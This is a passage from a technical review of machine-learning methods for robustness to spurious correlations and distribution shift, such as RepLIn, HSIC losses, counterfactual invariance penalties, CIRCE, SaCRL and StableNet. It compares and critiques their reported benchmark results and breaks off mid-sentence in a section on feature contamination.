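Requiring F_A and F_B to be uncorrelated in the interventional data allows the correct arrangement, in which F_A uses only the measurement of A and F_B uses only the measurement of B. It also allows the reverse and some mixtures of the two measurements, so the prediction error has to rule these out. With 1% interventional data, the total training error for A and B is 1.00 for the correct arrangement, 1.02 for the reverse, and 1.34 if the features are the sum and difference of the measurements. The reverse does almost as well as the correct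 arrangement because A and B are nearly always equal in training.

Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that the correct arrangement has a lower training error than the reverse if the share β of interventional data meets two conditions:

β ≥ 1 − 1/|w| and β ≥ min( σ_A² / (2σ_B² + σ_A²), σ_U² / (w_A² w² σ_A²) ).

Here σ_A² is the variance of A, σ_B² the variance of B under intervention, σ_U² the noise in the measurement of A, and w_A the scale of A in that measurement. In the example, these conditions require β to be at least a third, or at least a half if w were 2. They are sufficient but not necessary. With unlimited data, any positive share is enough in the example, though a small share leaves a small margin that noise in a finite sample could easily hide.

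### Tests of RepLIn

The main test uses a synthetic dataset called Windmill, whose points form the blades of a windmill. A determines the blade, and B determines the distance from the centre. The blades are curved, which makes A harder to learn than B. B equals A in ordinary data but is set by a coin toss in interventional data.

ERM trained on 39,600 ordinary and 400 interventional examples predicted A correctly for 99.97% of ordinary test points but only 58.56% of interventional ones. A version that drew ordinary and interventional examples equally often during training reached 68.65% on the interventional points. The normalised HSIC between F_A and F_B on those points was 0.79 for ERM and 0.54 for the balanced version.

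Sreekumar and Boddeti then trained many networks of different sizes with this resampled ERM. The rank correlation between feature dependence and the relative loss of accuracy was 0.81. Every network that lost a lot of accuracy had strongly dependent features, but networks with strongly dependent features often lost none, so dependence seems to make the failure possible but not inevitable.

The next table shows the percentage of interventional points for which each method predicted A correctly, averaged over five runs. Fish, SAGM and GroupDRO are general methods for training robust networks, and the table gives the best of the six such methods tested.

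| Method | 1% interventional | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.2 | 59.5 | 62.8 | 76.9 |
| Resampled ERM | 70.2 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Best general method | 73.9 (Fish) | 79.9 (SAGM) | 80.4 (GroupDRO) | 80.1 (GroupDRO) |
| RepLIn | 67.5 | 73.6 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Resampled RepLIn | 78.4 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 88.5 |

Resampled RepLIn performs best in every column. The penalty alone isn't enough when interventional data are scarce, since RepLIn without resampling does worse than resampled ERM at 1% interventional data. Resampled ERM is also a fairly weak baseline. Half of its examples are ordinary ones, where A and B always agree, so the two agree in 75% of its training data and B still helps predict A. Weighting the examples to make A and B independent across the training data would remove B's predictive value and require only the same labels.

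With 50% interventional data, Sreekumar and Boddeti measured how much the distribution of F_A changed when B changed and A did not. On a scale where zero means no change, the average was 0.48 for ERM and 0.17 for RepLIn, so F_A depended less on B with RepLIn, as intended.

They also tested RepLIn on CelebA, a collection of labelled face photographs. They selected photographs so that gender depended on smiling in the ordinary data but not in the interventional data. RepLIn's relative loss of accuracy was 4% to 7% lower than that of resampled ERM, and the rank correlation between dependence and loss was 0.86. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, they made toxicity match mentions of women in the ordinary data. RepLIn again lost less accuracy than resampled ERM, though its penalty reduced dependence less effectively as the share of interventional data approached 1%.

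The "interventional data" in these tests are photographs or comments selected so that the two labels are independent. No one actually intervened on an attribute such as a person's smile. This makes RepLIn easier to apply than its name suggests, but the user still needs both labels for the training examples and must know which examples were selected.

A larger synthetic test shows how much data the method can require. It has two independent causes, A and B, and three variables that are logical functions of them, such as "A or B". With 50% interventional data, RepLIn predicted A with 95.4% accuracy after an intervention on "A or B", compared with 79.7% for resampled ERM. At 30%, the gain was about 2.5 points. At 10% and 5%, RepLIn was worse in nine of twelve comparisons.

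### Errors that are independent of the input

Greenfeld and Shalit (2019), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, require no interventions and no labels for spurious features. They assume that

Y = f*(X) + noise,

where the noise is independent of the input X. The errors of the correct model f* consist only of this noise, so they too are independent of X. Greenfeld and Shalit therefore train a model h to minimise HSIC between X and the error Y − h(X), an idea they take from work on causal discovery. The features inside the model can depend on one another in any way. Adding a constant to h doesn't change this loss, so they correct the average error after training.

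They illustrate the benefit with an input X that is 0 or 1 and a label Y = X. One model always answers 1, and another answers X − 0.01. If only one example in 20,000 has X = 0, the first model has the smaller mean squared error, 0.00005 against 0.0001. But if zeros become as common as ones used to be, the first model's mean squared error rises to almost 1. The second model's answers are always 0.01 too low, so its error is independent of X, and adding the average error to every answer removes it.

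The guarantee covers covariate shift. Let w(x) be the ratio of the test density to the training density, and let ℓ be the loss as a function of the error R = Y − h(X). The average of w over the training data is 1, so the increase in loss after the shift is

E[w(X) ℓ(R)] − E[ℓ(R)] = Cov(w(X), ℓ(R)).

If R is independent of X, this covariance is zero for any w. If R is nearly independent of X, a kernel measure of dependence bounds the covariance for all functions w and ℓ whose norms are below M_F and M_G, respectively. This protects the model against every shift that a sufficiently smooth w can describe.

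Greenfeld and Shalit print the limit on the covariance as M_F · M_G · HSIC, but it should contain the square root of HSIC, because the largest covariance is a singular value and HSIC is a sum of squared singular values. In the earlier example of A and A², HSIC is 0.0138, but two functions of norm 1 have a covariance of 0.034, which exceeds the printed limit. The corrected limit still goes to zero with HSIC, but more slowly, because HSIC must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the limit.

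The experiments give mixed support. In one, Greenfeld and Shalit trained linear models to predict bicycle rentals from the weather in three seasons, then tested them on the fourth. The HSIC loss gave a lower error variance than least squares in six of eight tests, but by only 0.1 or 0.2 in five of them. Its variance was higher by 0.6 and 0.9 in the other two tests, and the two methods have the same average over all eight.

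The results are better on microscope images of mouse cells, where the task is to recognise which of seven fluorescent proteins stains the cell. The table gives accuracy without averaging over altered copies of the test images.

| Test images | Standard loss | HSIC loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same plates and wells as training | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Different wells | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| Different plates and days | 91.7% | 93.4% |
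| Different day and microscope | 93.8% | 95.3% |

The gain is about twice as large on the last two sets as on the first two. But the HSIC loss also helps without shift, so robustness to shift explains only part of its advantage. The theory fits this task less closely, because class labels don't equal a function of the image plus independent noise. Greenfeld and Shalit justify the loss here on the grounds that the error is the gradient of the usual classification loss. If the error is independent of the image, no group of images needs a different correction from the rest.

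### A known nuisance

Researchers can often name something that shouldn't influence a prediction. For example, changing an actor's name in a film review shouldn't change the predicted rating. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a nuisance Z if its output would have been the same had Z been different. Researchers rarely have both versions of a review, so Veitch and colleagues derive independence conditions that any invariant predictor must meet in ordinary data. They show that the right condition depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

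If the label causes the input, an invariant prediction must be independent of Z among examples with the same label:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". The invented set of 1,000 photographs shows why the condition on Y is necessary. The animal is the label and largely determines what the image looks like, and the background is the nuisance. A perfect classifier answers "dog" for 90% of the pictures with water and 10% of those without, so its answers depend on the background. Among dogs, however, it always answers "dog", whatever the background. A penalty that demanded full independence from the background would reject this classifier. The best classifier that meets the stricter demand is right for only 60% of the training photographs.

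If the input causes the label, and a common cause links the label to the nuisance, the right condition is

f(X) ⊥ Z.

Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many readers find a product review helpful. Readers vote after reading the text, so the text is a cause of the label. The nuisance is the review's sentiment. Suppose a review gets one vote for being detailed and another for being about a book, and that book reviews are always positive and other reviews always negative. If books and other products get detailed reviews equally often, detail is independent of sentiment, and so is a predictor based on detail. But among reviews with exactly one vote, every negative review is detailed and no positive one is. Requiring independence given the number of votes, the kind of condition that was right for the photographs, would therefore penalise this predictor.

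Data selection can also link the label to the nuisance. Suppose sentiment has no effect on votes, but a website removes many of the positive reviews that get no votes. Among the remaining reviews, sentiment predicts votes and, through votes, detail. Sentiment and detail are still independent among reviews with the same number of votes, so f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is the right condition even though the input causes the label.

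### Why these conditions help under shift

Veitch and colleagues consider shifts that change the non-causal link between Y and Z but keep the causal relations and the frequency of each label the same. They prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest loss in training is also the best invariant predictor after such a shift. When the input causes the label, the theorem also requires the link to be purely spurious. If the link comes from a common cause, that cause must add to the label without changing the effect of the relevant inputs.

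*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for handling changes in the link between labels and data sources, gives a short derivation for the version that conditions on the label. If f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, then

P(f(X) = ŷ) = ∑_y P(f(X) = ŷ | Y = y) · P(Y = y).

Z does not appear on the right-hand side. If a classifier recognises 95% of dogs in water and 95% of dogs on land, changing the proportion of dogs in water cannot change its accuracy on dogs.

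This protection also covers cases that sample weights based only on the inputs can't handle. The shift in the earlier blurred photograph example isn't a covariate shift, but a classifier that meets the condition keeps its accuracy as long as each combination of animal and background produces the same kinds of image as before.

Invariance can also discard useful information. Part of the input may depend on the nuisance and yet affect the label in the same way everywhere. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review, and readers may find longer reviews more helpful. Veitch and colleagues find that an invariant predictor isn't always the best predictor under the worst shift, because it ignores information such as this extra length.

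### Tests on text

Veitch and colleagues enforced the conditions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the mean embeddings of two distributions. For a nuisance Z with two values, the unconditional penalty is the MMD between the predictions for Z = 0 and those for Z = 1. The conditional penalty computes this distance separately for each label and adds up the results. They tested both penalties on BERT, a language model, in several experiments.

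The first test used Amazon reviews in which the words "the" and "a" were altered to encode a random bit. The bit agreed with the review's score 30% of the time in training. Reviewers write the text to explain their score, so the label causes the input, and the label-conditional penalty is the correct one. With that penalty, reversing the bit changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels, compared with at least 2.8% with the unconditional penalty. In a related measurement, the unconditional penalty stabilised the predicted probabilities only by greatly reducing accuracy.

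The next test used the sentiment of real reviews as the nuisance. The two tasks were to predict whether a product had the tag "Clothing", which is a cause of the text, and to predict helpfulness, which is an effect of it. Veitch and colleagues then replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In each task, the penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to this change. The unconditional penalty made predictions of the clothing tag more sensitive to it.

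They also varied how often sentiment and label agreed. When the two agreed in 30% of the training examples but 80% of the test examples, ordinary training did worse than chance on the helpfulness task. The matching penalties gave more stable accuracy across the test sets but somewhat lower accuracy under training conditions.

A third test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "not" are much more common in contradictions. The label-conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, with a small loss in overall accuracy, while the unconditional penalty gave no improvement. Too large a penalty made the network give the same answer for every pair.

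### Independence is not invariance

A predictor can meet these conditions without being counterfactually invariant. Let Z and U be independent fair coin tosses, and let the prediction be their exclusive-or. The prediction is independent of Z, but changing Z while keeping U fixed always changes it. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a two-valued prediction would change if the nuisance changed. They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, invariant predictors can use only variables that the nuisance doesn't affect, so if it affects all of them, only a constant prediction is invariant.

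This gap matters less for accuracy under shift, because the derivation for the label-conditional version requires only independence within each label and a stable process for generating the inputs. The gap matters more if each individual decision must be unaffected by the nuisance, as some definitions of fairness require.

### Labels with many values

When the label has only a few values, a program can measure dependence separately for each value. This is impossible with a continuous label, because hardly any two examples share the same value. Even with ten classes and a nuisance variable that takes two values, a batch of 128 has only about six examples per combination.

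*A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2020) defines the Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC). For each value of the label, HSCIC is the distance between two embeddings, one of the joint distribution of the feature and nuisance given that value, and one of the product of their separate distributions given that value. With suitable kernels, it is zero for almost all label values if and only if the feature and nuisance are independent given the label. Estimating these embeddings takes three regressions on the label. Two involve the learned features, which change during training, so the program has to repeat those two for every batch.

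Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, need only one regression, which they run before training. Their measure, CIRCE, first predicts the kernel functions of the nuisance from the label. Subtracting the prediction leaves the part of the nuisance that the label doesn't explain. If F is the learned representation, and φ and ψ are the lists of functions that belong to the kernels, then

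CIRCE = ‖ E[ φ(F) ⊗ ψ(Y) ⊗ (ψ(Z) − E[ψ(Z) | Y]) ] ‖²,

where ⊗ forms all products of entries from the lists. With rich enough kernels, CIRCE is zero if and only if F ⊥ Z | Y.

An example shows why the formula includes ψ(Y). Let Y and Z be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let F = YZ. Once Y is known, F determines Z. The average of F · Z is zero because F rises with Z when Y = 1 and falls with Z when Y = −1. The average of F · Y · Z is 1, which reveals the dependence between F and Z given Y.

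The regression before training can use far more data than a batch contains. Pogodin and colleagues prove that, under favourable conditions, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√B + 1/M^(1/4), where B is the batch size and M is the number of examples used for the regression. Halving the second term takes sixteen times as many examples. *DISCO* (2025) targets the same condition with a conditional version of distance correlation.

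### Two blocks of features

Some methods divide a representation into two blocks and control dependence between the blocks, or between a block and the input or label. Features within a block can still depend on one another.

*H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned mask to divide the features into a salient block, which alone feeds the classifier, and a non-salient block for everything else. It penalizes the HSIC between the input and the salient block to remove unnecessary detail, and the HSIC between the label and the non-salient block to keep useful information out of that block. Miklautz and colleagues prove that the number of salient features and the first penalty together limit how much predictions change, on average, when the input changes.

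They tested this on images of two digits side by side, with labels only for the left one. An ordinary network and H-SPLID both recognised about 97% of the left digits. When an attacker altered the right digit to cause as many errors as possible, accuracy fell to 31.76% for the ordinary network and 87.46% for H-SPLID. This difference can't be attributed to the HSIC penalties alone, because H-SPLID's loss also has two terms that gather salient features around their class averages and non-salient features around the overall average.

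The test concerns a part of the image that is irrelevant to the label, but a spurious feature is harder for H-SPLID because it predicts the label in training. In the set of 1,000 photographs, storing the background in the non-salient block would increase the penalty for dependence on the label. The mask also favours features that vary much less within a class than overall. If water counts as 1 and land as −1, the background has a variance of 1 overall but only 0.36 within a class, so it looks salient.

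*Deconfounding Causal Inference through Two-Branch Framework with Early-Forking* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies HSIC between two blocks of features learned from wearable motion sensor data. One branch of the network learns which activity a person is doing, and the other learns which domain the data come from, such as a particular person. The paper reports better results than eleven other methods on new people, new datasets and new sensor positions. *CausalDisenSeg* (Liu, Zou and Hong, 2026) similarly separates the anatomy in brain scans from the style of the image. Both methods combine HSIC with other components.

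Full independence between blocks can also be the wrong condition here, for example if the men in the training data run more often than the women. Xiong and colleagues allow for such an association in their causal diagram.

### Covariance against HSIC in single cells

Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues (2026) directly compare linear and nonlinear penalties between blocks in *When Covariance Is Not Enough*. (This is not the Träuble who studied correlated factors.) Their network represents a cell with a block of known properties, such as its type and tissue, and a block of unknown ones, which has to include the donor's identity. To predict what a cell from the colon would look like in the ileum, the last part of the small intestine, they change the tissue in the first block and decode the result. The prediction should keep what is particular to the donor.

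The simulated data cover 240,000 cells from 150 donors, with 20 donors kept out of training. In one simulation, being in the ileum shifts gene activity by the same amount for every donor. In the other, it triples each donor's deviation from the average for a group of 150 genes. Tissue then has zero covariance with the activity of these genes, but the variance between donors is nine times as large in the ileum.

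The table gives the distance between the predicted cells and the donor's real cells, divided by the distance between the average donor's cells and those real cells. Values below 1 mean the prediction captured something particular to the donor.

| Effect of tissue | Penalty | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shift for all donors | Covariance | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Same shift for all donors | Normalised HSIC | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
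| Same shift for all donors | Both | 0.03 | 0.24 | 2.02 |
| Triples donor differences | Covariance | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Triples donor differences | Normalised HSIC | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Triples donor differences | Both | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2.16 |

The covariance penalty works as well as HSIC when the effect is a simple shift, but fails at every strength when the effect is on the variance. We would expect this if nonlinear dependence were the obstacle. However, the combined penalty fails in both simulations at the highest weight, where the edited cells no longer resemble real ones.

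Traeuble and colleagues used real cells from patients with inflammatory bowel disease to predict how one type of rectal stem cell would look in the ileum. The ratio, here relative to the closest existing group of cells, was 0.95 or 0.96 with the covariance penalty and 0.41 with both penalties. The best weight was 10, twenty times the best in the simulation. Each result comes from a single run, and the real data include only one cohort and one held-out cell type. The researchers also tested edited cells rather than a classifier's accuracy after a shift.

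### When the causal structure is unknown

Most of these methods need information that an ordinary training set lacks. Even labels for the nuisance don't determine which independence condition to impose. With those labels, one can instead reweight the data without choosing between causal diagrams, so the penalties justify their extra assumptions only if they perform better than reweighting.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to choose the condition from the data. Their method, SaCRL, needs examples from several environments, such as different hospitals. It measures how strongly a representation F violates each of three conditions, where E is the environment:

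- F ⊥ E | Y, which suits labels that cause the input;
- Y ⊥ E | F, which requires the features to predict the label in the same way everywhere;
- F ⊥ E, which requires the features to have the same distribution everywhere.

The training penalty is a smooth version of the smallest violation, so it gradually concentrates on the condition that the network can meet most easily while still predicting the label. In simulations with 5,000 examples, SaCRL found the correct condition in at least 95% of runs. On five tests built from published causal networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs.

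A test on coloured digits shows that choosing the right condition may not be enough. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour matches the label in 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% at test time. Test accuracy was 27.2% for ERM, 10.3% for CIRCE and 45.2% for SaCRL. All three did worse than guessing, which would give 50%. CIRCE imposed the right condition, but its accuracy was close to the 10% that a classifier using only colour would get.

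One likely reason is that the nuisance variable given to CIRCE was the environment, not the colour. Among images with the same label, the share with the matching colour differs only slightly between the two training environments, so even a network that relies entirely on colour barely violates the condition. With colour labels, the violation would be much easier to detect.

SaCRL also beat ERM by 2.1 points on PACS and 4.4 on VLCS when the image encoder was fixed. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty strength using accuracy on the test domains, which a user could not do in advance. None of the three conditions held exactly on PACS. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network and tested it on the PACS photographs, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%.

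## Do the gains hold up in tests by other researchers?

Other researchers have rarely tested StableNet itself. Some have used its weighting method for text, sound and recommendations, but on image benchmarks they sometimes quote published scores instead of running StableNet themselves. *EiHi Net* (2022), for example, takes StableNet's average results on NICO from an earlier paper. Such comparisons can mislead, because the choice of network can affect scores more than the choice of method. One reduced version of EiHi Net recognised 28.6% of the animals in its NICO test with ResNet-18 and 48.7% with VGG16, another standard network.

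Guo and colleagues reran a closely related method, the linear weighting method of Kuang and colleagues, on NICO. Their own method, using ResNet-50, was the most accurate on all seven test sets, which mixed common and rare backgrounds in different proportions. But they copied the scores of three other methods, all built on a simpler network, from an earlier paper.

### A larger test by StableNet's authors

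*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) compares StableNet with 15 other methods on about 232,000 photographs in 80 classes. Five of its six authors also wrote the StableNet paper, so this isn't an independent test. But it is fairer than the original experiments, because the researchers reimplemented the methods on the same network, ResNet-50.

The table gives percentage accuracies. The last column is for a network trained on other images from the test domains, which shows roughly how much improvement is possible.

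| Setting | ERM | StableNet | Best other method | Trained on test domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same domains for all classes, varied test domains | 77.62 | 78.84 | 79.50 (SWAD) | 85.53 |
| Same domains for all classes, test domains of one kind | 79.08 | 80.15 | 80.67 (EoA) | 86.29 |
| Different domains for each class, misleading backgrounds | 74.19 | 77.37 | 76.22 (EoA) | 84.60 |
| Different domains for each class, no misleading backgrounds | 78.01 | 78.19 | 79.62 (EoA) | 86.18 |

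In the last two settings, two backgrounds dominate each class in training. In the third row, a background common for one class in training can appear with another class in testing, which can lead the network to predict the wrong class. In the fourth row, the dominant backgrounds never appear in testing, so they can't cause this error. StableNet gains 3.2 points over ERM in the third row and only 0.2 in the fourth, as we would expect if it works by weakening spurious links. Even in the third row, it closes only about 31% of the gap between ERM and the network trained on the test domains.

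SWAD averages a network's parameters over many training steps, and EoA combines several averaged networks. Neither method is designed to make features independent, yet EoA beats StableNet in three of the four settings.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy varies between random seeds. For StableNet, the standard deviation was 0.05 points on NICO++ and 1.25 on PACS. StableNet's original lead of 4.8 points over ERM on PACS is nearly four times the standard deviation there, but its deficit of 0.46 points to RSC is smaller than that standard deviation.

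They argue that some of the error on older benchmarks such as PACS is unavoidable because the relation between image and label differs between domains. To measure this, they trained one network on the training domains and another on the test domains, then compared their predictions. On a scale where 0 means complete agreement, disagreement was 0.43 to 0.54 on PACS and 0.15 to 0.19 on NICO++. But this measure also counts ordinary failures to generalise, because a network trained on photographs can misclassify a sketch of a dog even though the correct label is still "dog".

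### Why tuning matters

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for comparing methods under the same conditions. The comparison covered fourteen methods, seven datasets and three rules for choosing settings, but did not include StableNet. On average, carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the specialised methods.

Tuning is difficult because a user doesn't have labelled data from the future test distribution. A researcher who chooses settings by their accuracy on the test domain uses information the user won't have, and may choose a setting that scored well by chance. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, but each measured accuracy varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest of the 20 accuracies will be 1.9 points too high. If the researcher runs the baseline with only one setting, the new method will seem about 1.9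 points better on average, even if the two methods are equally good.

Random variation can be much larger than one point. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of real-world shifts, includes tissue images from several hospitals. With ordinary training, accuracy on images from a new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten random seeds. With three runs per method, the difference between two average scores would have a standard error of about 5.2 points, so most of the gains in this field would be too small to distinguish from chance. *WILDS* therefore calls for ten runs per submission on this dataset.

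In the follow-up, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), most methods did not improve on ERM, despite careful tuning and extra unlabelled data. Randomly altering image colours during training raised accuracy on the tissue images from 70.8% to 82.0%. The colour changes imitate differences in how hospitals stain their samples, so this method relies on knowing what is likely to change.

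Two results for methods related to StableNet suggest that decorrelating features alone yields little gain on standard benchmarks. *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2024) reports results for VNE, a penalty that controls how evenly variance is spread over the directions of the representation. With DomainBed's default settings, VNE scored 80.5% on PACS, compared with 79.8% for ERM. VNE's advantage came mostly from cartoons, and it was slightly worse than ERM on art paintings and sketches.

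The other related method is CIRL, from *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2022), which pushes features towards independence. It alters images in the same way as a competing method, FACT, so comparing the two roughly isolates the effect of the rest of CIRL. CIRL beat FACT by 1.0 point on digits and 0.56 on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects. Part of that gain may come from another component of CIRL, which makes the network use more of its features.

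### Two kinds of shift and larger encoders

*OoD Bench* (2022) offers a reason why specialised methods so often fail to beat ERM. It distinguishes diversity shift, where the test data contain something new, such as an unfamiliar style, from correlation shift, where a familiar feature relates differently to the label. Removing dependence between features addresses correlation shift, but PACS, whose domains differ in style, mainly tests diversity shift.

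Some methods clearly beat ERM under correlation shift. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of training images, and the usual measure is accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), ERM scored 64.9% on this measure, with a spread of 1.5 points, and a method called LfF scored 79.1%, with a spread of 2.5. LfF gives more weight to examples on which a deliberately biased network does poorly, so it needs no background labels and doesn't try to make features independent. It also raised accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5% when the background matched in every training image, where no sample weights could make bird and background independent.

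Larger pretrained encoders raise accuracy further. In *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024), one method scored 89.0% on the worst combination in Waterbirds with ResNet-50 and 93.6% with ViT-H-14, a very large vision transformer. The paper gives no ERM score for the larger network, so we can't tell how much special training improves on ERM there. The paper's ERM score for ResNet-50 is 60.0%, nearly five points below the 2025 figure, which again shows how much baselines vary between papers.

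*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) includes ERM with a pretrained vision transformer. On NICO++, ERM scored 79.6%, four specialised methods scored between 79.5% and 79.7%, SWAD scored 80.8%, and MMD scored 69.7%. With a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, ERM scored 49.1% and SWAD scored 55.3%. SWAD's lead over ERM was 6.2 points without pretraining and 1.2 with it, although the networks also differed. None of these methods removes dependence between features, so the value of StableNet's weighting for strong pretrained encoders remains uncertain.

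### Text classification

*Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant* (Dou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) applies StableNet's weighting to BERT. Its method, DePro, also has a purification step that strengthens the link between a sentence's representation and the words that matter most for the prediction.

They trained models on MNLI and on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against evidence, then tested them on data designed to expose shortcuts. HANS contains sentence pairs that mislead models relying on shared words. For instance, "The judge near the lawyer smiled" contains every word of "The lawyer smiled" but does not imply it. FEVER Symmetric breaks the link between the wording of a claim and its label. The table gives percentage accuracies, averaged over five seeds.

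| Version | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric 1 | FEVER Symmetric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.3 | 61.1 | 85.4 | 55.2 | 63.2 |
| Weighting only | 82.6 | 68.7 | 83.6 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| Purification only | 84.7 | 63.2 | 85.9 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| Both | 83.2 | 70.3 | 84.5 | 65.2 | 69.2 |

Weighting alone raises scores by 4.7 to 9.1 points on these three shifted tests and lowers them by nearly two points on ordinary data. We would expect this pattern if the weights make BERT rely less on shortcuts, because shortcuts still help on ordinary data.

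The gains may be somewhat too high, because Dou and colleagues seem to have chosen settings separately for each shifted test. The best number of random functions for the first symmetric test was half that for the second, although both tests use models trained on FEVER. A user would have to choose one setting in advance.

Dou and colleagues replaced the weighting with a β-VAE, which lowered accuracy on HANS from 70.3% to 67.3%, but they did not compare random cosines with plain decorrelation. They also tracked dependence during training, and the average covariance between random functions fell with the weighting but barely changed without it. The weights minimise this covariance, so its fall mainly shows that the optimisation worked. They also print StableNet's questionable covariance formula, and if they used it, considerable dependence could remain even when the value is low.

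### Fake audio

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest thing to an outside test of StableNet in *Generalized Fake Audio Detection via Deep Stable Learning*. They added StableNet's weighting to four existing networks that detect synthetic speech, without changing the networks' own settings. They trained on recordings from 2019 and tested on three sets, two of which add the effects of telephone lines or audio compression.

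The table gives equal error rates, where lower is better. An equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags.

| Network | 2019 test, without → with weights | Telephone | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.52 → 1.38 | 9.96 → 9.40 | 20.45 → 19.09 |
| AASIST-L | 1.26 → 1.14 | 11.44 → 8.02 | 22.40 → 19.67 |
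| RawNet2 | 4.72 → 4.47 | 11.04 → 8.69 | 22.13 → 21.14 |
| TSSD | 2.12 → 2.00 | 17.75 → 15.83 | 32.10 → 29.55 |

The weights reduced the error in all twelve comparisons, which is encouraging. But Wang and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, and their largest gain depends on a choice they made using the test results. They tried making four groups of AASIST-L's features independent, and the table shows the result for the best group. With another group, the error on telephone recordings was 11.68%, slightly higher than without weights.

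They found that using more random functions generally improved performance on the 2021 recordings. They did not test linear decorrelation or measure how much dependence remained, and their paper gives the same questionable formula as StableNet.

### Recommendations and graphs

In *Stable and Adaptive Fusion for Multi-domain Multi-task Recommendation*, Fei, Luo and colleagues (2026) used similar weights in a system that predicts clicks and later actions, such as purchases. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the system ranks a positive example above a negative one, and averaged the results over five seeds.

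| Version | Public data | Company data |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing method | 0.6282 | 0.7148 |
| Their method without the weights | 0.6309 | 0.7233 |
| Their full method | 0.6378 | 0.7328 |

The weights account for about 72% of the lead over the best competing method on the public data and 53% on the company data. But the same domains appear in training and testing, so this experiment doesn't show what happens in a new domain.

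Fei and colleagues print a different covariance formula, in which the sample weight appears only once. For the set of 1,000 photographs, it gives the correct weights of 5 and 5/9. They did not test their method against linear decorrelation. The correlation between features' contributions to the predictions was 0.21, compared with 0.52 and 0.58 for two other systems. This correlation describes how the system uses its features, so the features themselves could still be dependent.

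For graphs, such as molecules, *Generalizing Graph Neural Networks on Out-Of-Distribution Graphs* (2021) presents StableGNN, which also learns sample weights. Its two versions placed first six times and second twice across eight datasets, and accuracy consistently fell when the weighting term was removed. Removing the term can't separate the effects of linear and nonlinear dependence.

Other graph methods typically make only small gains on benchmarks. On GOOD's *Leaderboard*, ERM scored 69.55 on molecules with unfamiliar structures, with a standard deviation of 2.39 over ten runs. IRM, a form of invariant learning, scored 70.17, and CORAL, which matches feature covariances between domains, scored 70.69. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025) lists newer methods, the best of which scored 71.98 on the same test. On a synthetic dataset, the best method led ERM by 13.8 points, but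 its scores had a standard deviation of 8.5.

### Features with no link to the label

A network can also fail because of background features that don't predict the label at all. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, argue that this problem differs from spurious correlation and may be more important. (This Zhang is not the lead author of StableNet.)

They first tested whether a network can learn robust features when given them as targets. Their teachers were pretrained encoders such as CLIP, which was trained on a large collection of images and captions and performs well under many distribution shifts. For each teacher, they trained a randomly initialized student with the same architecture to reproduce the teacher's features on the training images. They then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features.

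Across six teachers and eight datasets, the students were about as accurate as the teachers on ordinary test images but much less accurate under shift. On the tests based on ImageNet, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers. Robustness means accuracy under shift beyond what is usual for networks with the same accuracy on ordinary images.

Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain this gap, because any link between the teacher's features and the label should affect teacher and student alike. But the student could also learn a spurious link between the image and the teacher's features. If most training images of dogs contain water, a student can partly reproduce the teacher's dog feature by detecting water. It will then fail on images of dogs on grass, which the teacher still recognizes.

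Their theoretical analysis isolates the new problem more clearly. Each input is a sum of core and background features:

x = ∑_core y zⱼ mⱼ + ∑_background zⱼ mⱼ.

The label y is 1 or −1, and the mⱼ are directions at right angles to one another. In training, each zⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the label and of the other zⱼ. The core features are enough to determine the label.

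A two-layer network with rectified linear units nevertheless learns the background too. During training, many units come to respond almost only to one class. A unit learns nothing from an example that leaves it inactive, so the average change in its weight for background feature j is proportional to

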